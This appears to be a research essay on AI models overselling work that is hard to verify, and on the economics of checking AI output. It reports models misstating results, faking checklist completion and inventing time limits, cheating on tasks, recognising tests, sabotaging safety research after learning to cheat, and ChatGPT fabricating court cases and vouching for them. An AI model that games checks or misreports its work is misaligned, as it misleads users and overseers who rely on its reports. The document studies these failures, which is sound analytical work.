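The models may just lack skill. An AI that doesn't realize its experiment is broken can't report the problem, which probably explains GPT-6 Astra's false finding. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI's researchers have to supervise agents closely because work that seems complete can need a lot of correction. But lack of skill doesn't explain the cases where the model knew about the problem, such as the failed script or the repeated training runs.

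Carelessness doesn't explain why reporting errors so often make the model's work look better than it is. A careless model should sometimes report finished work as unfinished. If each of ten mistakes were equally likely to make the work look better or worse, all ten would make it look better only about once in a thousand times. Greenblatt virtually never saw a model say that it might have done a poor job. He did see models call a difficult task impossible when it probably wasn't, but that also excuses the model. However, people are more likely to notice and remember being misled than being pleasantly surprised, and nobody in these studies counted the mistakes that made the work look worse.

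Another possibility is that models misbehave because the tasks are too hard for them, whether or not anyone can check the result. Rogero describes a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman showing that models that don't cheat on standard tasks may cheat on harder versions. Greenblatt's tasks were mostly both hard to do and hard to check, so his experience can't separate the two causes. An experiment could separate them by giving models equally hard tasks and varying only how easily the grader could spot a gap in the work. If the overselling stayed the same, the difficulty of checking would explain less of it than Greenblatt thinks.

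Better instructions might help, as they did in Codex. Greenblatt tried many. He told Opus 4.5 to work thoroughly and resist stopping early, but it often didn't follow the instruction. When he gave it a checklist to complete before stopping, it made up time limits to justify skipping items. He then set up the software so that the model could stop only after stating that it had completed the checklist, and it sometimes stated this when it hadn't. He eventually found a combination that mostly worked, but it made the model slower and its output more bloated.

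METR tried simpler instructions in 2025, on a task where a model cheated in 80 per cent of attempts. Asking it not to cheat made no difference, and when it was asked to use only the methods the task's designer probably intended, it cheated in 95 per cent. The increase may be chance, because the published figures are all multiples of five, which suggests few attempts. Instructions seem to work best against a specific fault that the developer has already found and can measure, and a manager who doesn't know what is wrong with her memo can't write an instruction against it.

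### Does good conduct carry over?

Developers can't test a model on every kind of work, so they need it to behave well on tasks unlike those they trained it on. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment that Rogero describes, a model that learned to cheat in training also became much more likely to deceive people and to sabotage safety research. Further training with human feedback removed this behavior from casual chats but not from more complex tasks, so someone who tested the model only by chatting with it would have thought the problem was solved.

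Inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that cheating is allowed, worked better. It is meant to stop the model from learning to cheat when people don't want it to. Researchers don't fully understand why it works, and later work has found gaps in it. Greenblatt thought that neither this method nor training in good character had solved the problems he saw.

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported more encouraging results in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026). They trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehavior on one test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. The training transferred to a different task, since the models had practiced giving advice and the test had them face the dilemmas themselves. Training on documents that explained how Claude should act and why also helped. Training directly on cases like those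 in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

The last result matters most for hard-to-check work. If a developer finds that models omit obstacles and trains them on examples of omitted obstacles, the models may improve on that test and little else. Teaching the reasons for honesty seems more promising, but the lessons may not carry over from fictional dilemmas to a week of unsupervised research. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts.

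Nobody can directly measure how a model behaves on work that nobody can check. The closest substitute is a task with flaws that researchers know about but the model thinks they won't notice. Such tests are harder to run if the model can tell it is being tested. According to the GPT-6.2 system card, quoted in blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than its predecessor did. Good results on these tests are therefore becoming weaker evidence that models behave well elsewhere.

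### Greenblatt's predictions after eight months

In April 2026, Greenblatt gave about a 70 per cent chance that within a year the behavior he described would be much rarer, or at least no longer one of the main obstacles to using AI. He gave about a 45 per cent chance that it would almost completely disappear. Both predictions concern tasks that are as hard for the new models as his were for Opus 4.6. He was more confident that models would stop quitting early than that they would stop overselling their work, partly because companies have good commercial reasons to fix problems that customers notice. He thought similar problems would very probably persist on work that even experts struggle to judge.

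There are some signs of progress. In June, Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool, said Claude Fable 5 was the first model he had used that was so methodical about checking that it had really fixed a bug before saying it had, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. But Cherny works for the company that sells the model, and Fable 5 is also one of the two models that misreported their results to Epoch. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2, released in November, matches or outperforms its recent models on most measures of alignment, Hindustan Times reports. But Anthropic had also described Opus 4.5 and 4.6 favorably, which is one reason Greenblatt was so struck by how they behaved.

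The newest models still have similar faults. When experts used Claude Mythos 5.2, which is Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards, in biology exercises, Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" (quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). For example, the model overestimated how new a minor variation on existing work was. This may be an honest mistake, but it also oversells the work. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra seemed very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which might not be what the user wanted. This is one user's opinion, but it fits OpenAI's finding about unmentioned obstacles.

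Greenblatt gave a 45 per cent chance that these problems would almost completely disappear. With four months left, that looks too high. The milder prediction could easily come true, especially for Claude, which he observed most. To settle it, someone would need to give the latest models the kind of long, loosely specified projects that he gave Opus 4.6, and check the work in detail without relying on the models' own accounts of it.

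## Does the market draw AI companies towards hard-to-check work?

An AI company can produce a strategy memo cheaply, and a customer who can't tell good memos from bad ones may pay the same for either. That gives the company an incentive to sell such work before its models are good at it. The strength of this incentive depends on who bears the consequences of mistakes and how many mistakes customers notice.

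### Two costs that fall at different speeds

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, compare the cost of having AI do a task with the cost of verifying the result. They number all tasks from 0 to 1 in order of how hard they are to automate. For task number i:

cost to automate = i / K

cost to verify = w × t / S

K is the scale of automation, which combines computing power with the knowledge AI can learn from. A human expert has a wage w and a stock of experience S, and t is the time it takes to learn the truth about the work. AI takes over a task when automating it costs less than w. A firm can afford to check the result when verifying it costs less than B, its verification budget.

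Suppose the wage is 100, the expert's experience is 10 and the budget is 50. If it takes 1 day to learn whether a sorting function is correct, verifying it costs 10, which is within the budget. If it takes 500 days to learn whether a market-entry memo was right, verifying it costs 5,000, which is far over the budget. Doubling K halves the cost of producing each but doesn't change the cost of verifying either.

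The two tests divide work into four regimes. The names are from the paper, and the examples are only illustrations.

| | The firm can afford to check | The firm can't afford to check |
|---|---|---|
| AI costs less than a person | Safe Industrial Zone (a sorting function) | Runaway Risk Zone (a market-entry memo) |
| A person costs less than AI | Human Artisan Zone (fitting a kitchen) | Pure Tacit Zone (bringing up a child) |

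The measurability gap is the share of tasks that AI can do for less than a person, minus the share that people can afford to verify. If an economy has ten tasks of equal size, AI is cheaper at eight, and people can afford to check five, the gap is 0.8 − 0.5, or 0.3. But if only four of the tasks people can check are among AI's eight, the other four are in the Runaway Risk Zone, where AI is cheaper and people can't afford to check its work. The gap therefore understates the amount of unchecked AI work. Catalini and colleagues point this out, and use the gap as a rough gauge of pressure.

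They expect the gap to widen from both sides. More computing power lets AI do more tasks. Meanwhile AI takes over the routine work through which junior staff used to become experts, which they call the Missing Junior Loop. In the simplest version of the model, experience settles at this level:

experience = (time spent on routine work + time spent on practice exercises) / rate at which skills fade

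If junior staff lose half of that time, their experience eventually falls by half, and verification costs twice as much at the same wage. Hiring the few remaining experts may not help. An expert with twice the experience but three times the wage makes verification 50 per cent more expensive.

As evidence, the paper cites a finding that in occupations exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 16 per cent relative to other workers. This fits the account, but it doesn't measure anyone's skill at checking.

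### What the model proves and what it assumes

Given these formulas, Catalini and colleagues prove that AI will eventually be cheaper than people at every task if computing power keeps growing. They also prove that a fall in people's ability to verify never increases the share of tasks that are both automated and checked, and that bigger verification budgets, more practice or faster feedback never widen the gap and may narrow it.

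The first result is close to an assumption. The formula makes every task, including business strategy, cheaper to automate in proportion to K, but experiments on how far AI's skills carry over between tasks have had much more mixed results. Wages, verification budgets and the growth of computing power also come from outside the model, as do the claims that automation reduces people's routine work and that an AI checker shares the blind spots of the AI it checks.

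The share of tasks that AI can do cheaply can't exceed 100%. Once it reaches that limit, the gap can widen only if people become worse at checking or less willing to pay for it. The prediction that the gap will keep widening therefore depends heavily on people losing experience, which is the part of the argument with the least evidence.

The formula for verification is also debatable. A firm that waits two years for sales figures doesn't pay an expert for those two years. Catalini and colleagues reply that somebody is responsible for the outcome during that time, and that this responsibility is a cost. That seems right for a venture capitalist who has to answer for an investment, but less so for a reviewer who spends an afternoon on a memo and removes most of the serious errors.

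Nobody has fitted the model to data, so we can't use it to estimate how big the gap is or how fast it is growing. It is most useful for showing which quantities matter.

### A consultancy decides whether to check

The paper also argues that firms will use too much unchecked AI, because other people bear part of the risk. It measures the harm like this:

harm = (1 − τ) × (1 − share of AI work verified) × amount of AI work

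Here τ (tau) is how well the AI's behavior matches what people want, from 0 to 1. If a firm has AI write 1,000 memos and checks 600 of them, and τ is 0.9, the harm is 0.1 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 40 units. A profit-maximizing firm spends on verification until another dollar spent saves only a dollar of liability. So firms check more when they face more liability or use more AI, and less when the AI is better aligned. If a model only seems better aligned, firms will mistakenly check less.

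Catalini and colleagues only sketch this part of their argument and promise a full treatment later, so a made-up example may help. A consultancy sells market-entry memos for $2,000 each. The AI costs $20 per memo, and an expert check that would catch every serious error costs $800 per memo. One unchecked memo in ten contains an error that costs the client $10,000, so the average loss is $1,000 per unchecked memo. The consultancy's profit depends on how much of that loss it has to repay.

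| Share of losses the consultancy pays | Profit per unchecked memo | Profit per checked memo |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $980 | $1,180 |
| 80% | $1,180 | $1,180 |
| 50% | $1,480 | $1,180 |
| 10% | $1,880 | $1,180 |

The expert's check costs $800 and prevents $1,000 of losses, so it leaves the consultancy and its client $200 better off in total. But the consultancy saves money by skipping the check if it would have to pay less than 80 per cent of those losses.

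Competition makes this worse. At the 10 per cent level, an unchecked memo costs its seller $120 on average and a checked one costs $820. A rival that skips the check could charge $500 and make a good profit. If clients can't tell which memos an expert has checked, the careful consultancy has to drop the check or lose its clients.

Skipping a check is sometimes the right choice. If the expert charged $1,200, even a consultancy that paid for every loss would do better to skip it. A firm that orders a memo for its own use bears the whole loss, so it has no reason, on this argument, to be careless, although the employee who orders the memo may have her own reasons. The model therefore explains the behavior of firms that sell AI work better than that of firms that use it themselves.

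### Goods that buyers can't judge

In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni described credence goods, whose quality buyers can't judge at a reasonable cost even after using them. One of their examples was the removal of an appendix, after which the patient feels the same whether or not the appendix was diseased. By contrast, buyers can judge the colour of a shirt before they pay for it, and the taste of tinned fish once they open the tin.

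A buyer can mostly judge the sorting function by using it. The memo is closer to a credence good, whose quality is hard to judge even after use. People still buy surgery, car repairs and legal advice, so markets for such goods can work, and how they work gives some idea of what might keep sellers of AI advice honest.

Reputation helps if somebody eventually finds out the truth. A hospital can examine the appendixes a surgeon has removed and notice if most of them were healthy. AI has an advantage because one model may write millions of memos, and an auditor who studied a few hundred closely would learn something about the rest. But companies replace their models every few months, so a model's good record soon applies to a product they no longer sell.

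Liability makes sellers pay for bad work. In a large 2011 laboratory experiment on credence goods, the economists Uwe Dulleck, Rudolf Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter found that liability made the market work much better, while letting sellers build a reputation had little effect. Their liability rule made it impossible to sell a treatment too weak to solve the buyer's problem. Courts are much less reliable than that rule. A client who sues over a memo must show that a competent adviser would have advised something else, and experts may disagree about that.

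Licensing tests the seller instead of each piece of work. A doctor who signs off an AI's diagnosis puts her own licence at risk, which gives her a reason to check it. Management consultants generally don't need a licence, so licensing does little to make them check an AI's memo.

An insurer has its own money at stake and can hire specialists to inspect what it insures. In Murray's MIT Sloan article *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, Catalini expects AI companies to move into insurance and sell guaranteed results, which he calls "liability as a service." The companies that understand the risks well enough to insure them would then make the profits. But insurers need records of past losses to set a price, and they must agree with the customer on what counts as a loss. They can do that fairly easily for a payment sent to the wrong account, but if a memo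 advised a firm to stay out of a market, nobody may ever know whether there was a loss.

### What the training money buys

AI companies now pay large sums to professionals who grade their models' answers. *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026) describes one of them, Alice Chiao, a doctor who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford. She asks models about situations from her own career and corrects answers that are misleading, alarmist or unsafe. She works through Mercor, a company that recruits experts for AI developers in fields from medicine, law and finance to comedy and wine. These experts consult others in their field, write rubrics and grade answers against them. In February 2026, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook valued this industry at $17 billion or more.

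Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. About 91 per cent of that came from companies that build AI models, and its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Mercor pays around two-thirds of its revenue to the experts, or about $2.3 million a day.

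In November, Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, wrote in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026) that the United States has more than 800 occupations, each with work on which nobody has yet tested AI models. He also wrote that more than five million experts in Mercor's network were getting paid to train AI. If they had split the experts' pay for the first half of the year equally, each would have received about $80, so most of them can't be doing much of this work. Mercor had just over 30,000 working contractors in February, according to a Ukrainian summary of Business Insider's reporting, Мінфін's *Стартап Mercor платить понад $1 млн на день експертам у різних галузях* (2026).

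Foody sells this service, so his forecasts deserve some caution. But his customers' payments are good evidence that leading AI companies want their models to do professional work well beyond programming. The tests they use to measure progress now cover more of this work too. OpenAI's GDPval, from 2025, draws its tasks from 44 occupations, and experts compare the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. In October 2026, Scale Labs, the research arm of a Mercor competitor, published a benchmark of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, for which licensed clinicians wrote the rubrics.

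It is less clear that this money draws AI into work that nobody can check, because much of it pays for ways to check. Besides rubrics, companies buy training environments, which are simulated workplaces where a program can often score the AI's work. This year Mercor bought Deeptune, which had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for this purpose. Dwarkesh Patel says the leading companies are mainly betting that training a model on millions of verifiable tasks in thousands of such environments will make it a general problem-solver. By his account, they are spending billions of dollars to stay with checkable tasks for as long as they can.

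Whether a rubric makes work checkable depends on what it leaves out. Catalini and colleagues describe a Codifier's Curse, in which experts who mark an AI's work also produce the data that trains it to replace them. Each expert has reason to take the paid work, because someone else will if she doesn't. In their model, this data makes automation cheaper, but it makes verification cheaper only if the experts manage to write down what separates good work from bad. If they write down only what good work usually looks like, AI will get better at producing the work while people get no better at judging it.

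An August test by Scale Labs ran 16 AI systems on 750 real patient cases. All 16 gave a definite answer more often than the evidence justified. In up to a fifth of the correct verdicts, the system had relied on an explicitly prohibited investigation. Training that rewarded systems only for correct verdicts would have rewarded those too.

### Coding still comes first

AI companies show no sign of losing interest in programming, as we would expect if the market were pulling them strongly away from checkable work. In a second-quarter analysis, PitchBook (2026) estimated that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, was earning $2.5 billion a year and had 54 per cent of the market for coding in large companies. By comparison, Mercor's revenue across all customers and professions was running at $2 billion a year in June.

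This comparison gives only a rough sense of proportion, because it sets what customers pay for a product against what developers pay for training, and because some of Mercor's experts are programmers. The best evidence would be the companies' training budgets broken down by subject, which they don't publish. Scale Labs' output for 2026 is mixed. Besides the medical tests, it released a new version of one coding benchmark and contributed to another.

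Catalini and colleagues themselves say that the first successful AI products did things people can check in seconds, such as chat, images and short pieces of code. At first, customers pulled AI towards checkable work because it was useful straight away. Their model predicts this pull to change only when AI takes on longer tasks with more at stake.

That change may begin in programming. According to Murray, AI can write thousands of lines of code in minutes, more than anyone can realistically review, and companies often release it anyway. A hundred thousand lines that depend on one another are much harder to check than a sorting function.

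Coding also leads to AI research. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz reads the company's investor prospectus as a plan to have AI improve AI and a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if this fails. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Claude wrote 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's own code in September. Once AI writes nearly all the code, the remaining work is mostly deciding which experiments to run and what their results mean, which is hard to check. So a company that cared only about programming would still have a strong reason to train its models in judgement.

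### Customers punish the failures they notice

AI companies also lose money when their models fail. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz considers slow for the company. He thinks this was partly because users disliked several of its models while OpenAI's had improved, though others think the slowdown was seasonal. The first of the 88 risks in Anthropic's prospectus is that its models may behave in unintended or misaligned ways. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the listing doesn't show how worried Anthropic is, but investors will ask what it is doing to prevent such behaviour.

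This pressure works only on faults that someone notices. Suppose 10 memos in every 100 have a serious fault, and customers notice 6 of the 10. The developer trains the model to avoid whatever customers complain about. Noticed faults fall from 6 to 1, but the model learns to write more smoothly, and unnoticed faults rise from 4 to 6. Customers are better off, with 7 faults instead of 10. But complaints have fallen by more than 80 per cent and faults by only 30 per cent, so the developer and its customers will both overestimate the improvement.

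Greenblatt considered what commercial pressure would fix in his April 2026 post for Redwood Research. He was writing about AI research, which AI companies badly want to automate and which they can't fully automate with models that oversell their work. He saw four routes they might take:

1. They collect good enough data and grades for the research tasks that matter most to them and are fairly easy to verify. Other hard-to-check work may hardly improve.
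2. They concentrate on measures that are easy to check, and AI becomes so good at raising them that the rest doesn't matter. This does nothing for hard-to-check work.
3. They develop ways for people to supervise AI on tasks where experts mostly agree. This helps with some harder work, but not enough for people to hand over the hardest decisions.
4. They find general methods that make good behavior carry over from one kind of task to another. This could solve most or all of the problem, unless the AI is secretly working against its developers.

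Only the fourth route would help much with the memo, and a company doesn't need to take it if one of the others is cheaper. Greenblatt called this a rough treatment and wasn't sure of it. Overall, he thought commercial incentives might help a lot without solving the problem.

He also expected companies to train models on records of real use, since that is where customers run into faults. This could fix laziness and crude cheating. But the model's reward would then depend on what users and reviewers thought of its work, sometimes long afterwards, so work with a flaw nobody found would count as a success.

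Greenblatt expected the hardest cases to remain because companies have less reason to work on them and get weaker feedback when they do. His main example was AI safety research, such as how to control systems far more capable than people. Companies have a much stronger commercial reason to improve AI's strategy memos, because many more customers pay for strategy advice than for safety research, but they have difficulty telling whether they have succeeded. Greenblatt thought developers would eventually need tests of AI on open-ended work that is very hard to check, and that such tests would be difficult to build.

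## When do users delegate work without checking it?

Some customers accept an AI's work because they can't tell whether it is good. Others could check, but that takes time, and the employee who would do it often loses much less than her employer does if the work is wrong.

### A worker decides how hard to check

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) treats delegating and checking work as a trade-off. A worker can do a task by hand or give it to AI. If she gives it to AI, she also chooses how much effort to put into checking the result, on a scale from 0 to 1. When she finds a mistake, she redoes the task herself.

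payoff = (gain × chance of success) − (loss × chance of failure) − cost of effort

In the paper's main example, a worker gains 8 if the task succeeds and loses 6 if it fails. Her employer gains 14 or loses 12, and bears only 30 per cent of the cost of her effort. She succeeds 75 per cent of the time by hand, and the AI succeeds 65 per cent of the time. Suppose doing the task by hand costs her 3, which corresponds to an efficiency of 0.4 in the model. Using the AI costs nothing, and checking costs as much as the effort she puts in.

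| | Worker's payoff | Employer's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 8 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 − 3 = 1.5 | 14 × 0.75 − 12 × 0.25 − 0.3 × 3 = 6.6 |
| AI, unchecked | 8 × 0.65 − 6 × 0.35 = 3.1 | 14 × 0.65 − 12 × 0.35 = 4.9 |

When the worker gives the task to AI without checking the result, she is better off by 1.6 and her employer is worse off by 1.7. Her reasoning is sound, because the extra failures hurt her less than the work she avoids would.

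Whether she checks depends on how good she is at it, which the model calls her reliability:

chance of catching a mistake = 1 − 1 / (1 + 2 × reliability × effort)

At full effort, a worker with a reliability of 1 catches two-thirds of the AI's mistakes, and one with a reliability of 0.1 catches a sixth. If each worker chooses the effort that suits her best, the results are:

| Reliability | Checking effort | Mistakes caught | Worker's payoff | Employer's payoff |
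|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| 0.25 | 0.29 | 13% | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 38% | 3.5 | 7.2 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 56% | 3.9 | 8.4 |

A worker checks the AI's work only if her reliability at catching its mistakes is above about 0.19. The AI fails 35 per cent of the time. Redoing a failed task costs her 3 and succeeds three times in four, and a success is worth 14 more to her than a failure. Catching every mistake would therefore be worth an average of 0.35 × (14 × 0.75 − 3), or 2.625, per task. The first bit of checking gains her 2.625 × 2 × reliability per unit of effort and costs 1 per unit, so it is worthwhile only if her reliability is above 1/5.25, or about 0.19. Below that, she doesn't check at all, because each further bit of effort would catch fewer mistakes than the first.

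Above that point, the worker's checking effort rises steeply from zero. A worker with a reliability of 0.15 never checks, while one with a reliability of 0.3 checks with an effort of 0.43. That is still too little for the employer, who does better than with manual work only if the worker's reliability is above about 0.37.

Very efficient workers switch directly from doing the task by hand to using AI and checking its output. If the cost of doing the task by hand is only 1, the worker prefers it to unchecked AI. She works by hand until her reliability reaches 0.35, then switches to AI and checks with an effort of 0.75.

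Huang and colleagues chose these numbers to illustrate the model, so the numbers don't show how many real workers skip checks. They also fitted the model to one clinician reading chest X-rays. The clinician got 17 of 38 cases entirely right when working alone and 15 when working with an AI's help, which took about a third less time. The model describes this trade of accuracy for speed, but a difference of two cases could easily be chance.

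### Better AI and too much trust

A better AI can make the employer worse off. Suppose a worker can do a task by hand at a cost of 1 but has a reliability of only 0.1. She gets 3.5 from doing it by hand and 3.1 from using AI unchecked, so she does it herself and her employer gets 7.2. If the AI's success rate rises from 65 to 70 per cent, using it unchecked gives her 3.8. She switches, although the AI is still less accurate than she is, and her employer's payoff falls to 6.2.

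Skilled checkers can also stop checking if they trust the AI too much. In the first example, a worker with a reliability of 1 who believes the AI is right 95 per cent of the time expects too few mistakes to make checking worthwhile, so she doesn't check, and her employer gets 4.9 instead of 8.4. A confident report from an AI that oversells its work can raise her estimate of its accuracy without making the work any better.

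### What people hand over

Usage data from AI companies show that people are delegating more work to AI, but rarely show what happens to the work afterwards. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of use in which people simply gave Claude a task to complete rose from 27 to 39 per cent in eight months.

Users are also delegating longer tasks. NeuronFeed's *OpenAI research shows agents handling 8 hour tasks as Codex adoption soars* reports that by May 2026, about 70 per cent of sampled individual users had asked Codex for something that would take a person more than an hour, and a quarter had asked for more than eight hours of work. Users were counted if they had made even one such request, so the typical request may be much shorter.

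People increasingly use coding agents for writing and analysis as well as code. According to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026), about a fifth of Codex users are knowledge workers who are not developers, and their number is growing more than three times as fast as the number of developers. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) lists data analysis, research, and documents such as reports, memos and contracts among these workers' fastest-growing uses. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that writing and data analysis grew from about 10 to 20 per cent of sessions between October 2025 and April 2026.

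In those sessions, people made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do and 20 per cent of those about how to do it. But these figures count all decisions equally, regardless of their importance. A manager who asks for a memo comparing three countries has decided what to do, but Claude may then decide which market forecast to use, and that choice could settle the recommendation.

How closely people supervise depends partly on the product. In its June Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) compared how people used its products to produce a blog post or article. The median conversation had 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and Cowork, its tool for office work, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt. Anthropic also rated how much each conversation left to Claude's judgement, and the products still differed when it compared sessions that used the same model. Someone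 who sends one prompt may still read the article carefully before publishing it, but they have fewer chances to notice mistakes while it is being written.

### Do people rely on AI more when tasks are harder?

Huang and colleagues report that, in earlier studies, people relied more on AI advice when tasks were harder and less predictable, even where the AI was less accurate. In one set of online experiments, published in 2021 by Eric Bogert, Aaron Schecter and Richard Watson, participants estimated how many people were in photographs of crowds, and relied more on an algorithm's advice when the crowds were harder to count.

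This can be sensible, since someone who has no idea how many people are in a picture should give more weight to almost any advice. But people will rely on the AI too much if its accuracy also falls and they don't allow for that. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that, in data from November 2025, Claude saved people the most time on complex tasks but also failed at them more often. So people may have the most reason to delegate the tasks that most need checking.

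Counting a crowd is very different from doing a week's research, though, and people may take more care when their job depends on the answer. Anthropic's June data provide some evidence of this. In conversations about work from better-paid occupations, Claude produced more per turn, but users also took about one and a half times as many turns. The extra turns show that these users stayed involved, but they don't prove that anyone checked the result.

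### Twice the code, half the comments

Software is the best place to observe checking, because programmers usually record who reviewed each change. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output of code changes within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average number of monthly changes per active developer rose from 21 to 44.

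The number of changes grew to about 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers didn't keep up, and each had to handle about twice as many changes. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. As a result, about nine times as many changes had no human review.

The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but silently approved about twice as many as before. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of attention and given little of it to the rest of the changes. AI reviewers filled much of the gap, as the share of changes they reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

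The company saw no obvious fall in quality. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. So some of the lost review may have been worth little. But these measures miss slow damage, such as code becoming harder to maintain, and a bug can go unnoticed for years, as the one in binary search did. The company had unlimited AI budgets and an explicit target, so review may fall less at other firms.

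In open-source software, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that nobody else reviewed or commented on 79 per cent of the accepted changes that people made with AI, though some of these projects may have had nobody else to ask. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compared changes with and without signs of AI and found a typical gap in review rates of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally, so a small number of prolific contributors probably caused it. Among contributors the study calls fleet operators, the review rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to under 30 per cent. Most AI users may therefore get about as much review as anyone else, while a few produce a lot of code that mostly goes unreviewed.

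*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers and found no good evidence that using AI to review code removes their difficulty in keeping up with the volume of code. But overloaded teams may be the most likely to adopt AI review, which would hide some of its benefit.

### Much of the code never ships

AI coding tools have increased the amount of code developers write more than the amount of software they release, which suggests that people don't pass on everything AI writes. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Using all three generations of AI coding tools raised the number of saved changes by 180 per cent, the number of projects a developer worked on by 50 per cent and the number of releases by only 30 per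 cent. App stores had more new apps, but people's total use of new apps didn't grow.

Demirer and colleagues explain the drop with human bottlenecks such as review. They estimate that AI's output and human effort are very poor substitutes, with an elasticity of 0.25. As a simplified example, suppose both start at 1 and matter equally at one stage of production:

output = (0.5 × code⁻³ + 0.5 × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

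Doubling the code raises output by 21 per cent, and an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26 per cent.

This is evidence that users don't accept everything without checking it. Most of the extra code isn't released, either because people stop it or because they don't have time to deal with it. But a shortage of time also gives people a reason to skip checks. At the company that He and colleagues studied, managers had set a target for accepted changes, and human review declined. Developers without such a target can leave the code on their computers. The low use of new apps also suggests that much of the extra software wasn't worth releasing, though Demirer and colleagues couldn't measure its quality directly.

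### Six decisions that no court had made

In 2023, the passenger's lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury suit against an airline in New York federal court, filed a brief citing six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The airline's lawyers told the court they couldn't find the decisions. The lawyer who did the research had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it replied that it was and that he could find it in the standard legal databases. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they stood by the decisions after the court questioned whether they existed.

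Anyone with access to those databases could have checked the citations in a few minutes. The lawyer said he hadn't realized that ChatGPT could invent cases, so he resembles the skilled worker who overestimates the AI. He tried to check the citations only once, and he used ChatGPT to do it.

Models have become much better since then, and lawyers have had plenty of warning. Yet by late 2025, a public list by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin contained several hundred court decisions about invented material of this kind. We can't calculate a failure rate from the list because we don't know how many filings lawyers prepared with AI and checked properly. But it does show that some professionals skip the check even when it is easy and they can be penalized for skipping it.

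### Evidence that users choose well

The best evidence on the other side comes from people who know AI well. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025). They tended to give Claude work that was easy to verify, low-stakes or boring, and to keep strategy and design for themselves. One praised Claude for work "where validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort". More than half said they could fully delegate no more than 20 per cent of their work. These habits, which nobody forced on them, are almost exactly what the reply to the argument recommends.

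They also said that the boundary kept moving. In six months, design and planning grew from 1 to 10 per cent of their Claude Code use, and the number of actions Claude took without human input rose from about 10 to about 20. One engineer compared this to using Google Maps first for unfamiliar routes and eventually for the daily commute. A driver soon finds out whether the route worked, but trust that people build on tasks with quick feedback may carry over to tasks where they would never learn that it was misplaced.

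Experience seems to change how people supervise as well as how much. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites another Anthropic study, in which new users of Claude Code let it act without asking permission in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 per cent. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They had stopped approving every step and started watching for trouble. This works well if trouble is visible, as a failed test is, but if an AI chooses the wrong market forecast without any sign of a problem, the user has no reason to interrupt.

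Knowledge of the subject also helps. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, 15 per cent of novices' sessions ended in success with firm evidence, such as passing tests, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for intermediate and more expert users. More expert users also got Claude to do more per instruction, which fits the model, where people who check well gain the most from delegating. However, Claude judged users' expertise partly from what they asked it to verify. Users who ask for tests look more expert and also end up with more passing tests, so the figures probably exaggerate the benefit of expertise.

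This evidence suggests that many skilled users keep AI mainly to work they can judge. There is much less evidence about office workers who ask for reports and contracts, the fastest-growing group. Anthropic's engineers were also judging work in their own field, and their company understands its models' faults better than most customers do.

### Unchecked is not the same as uncheckable

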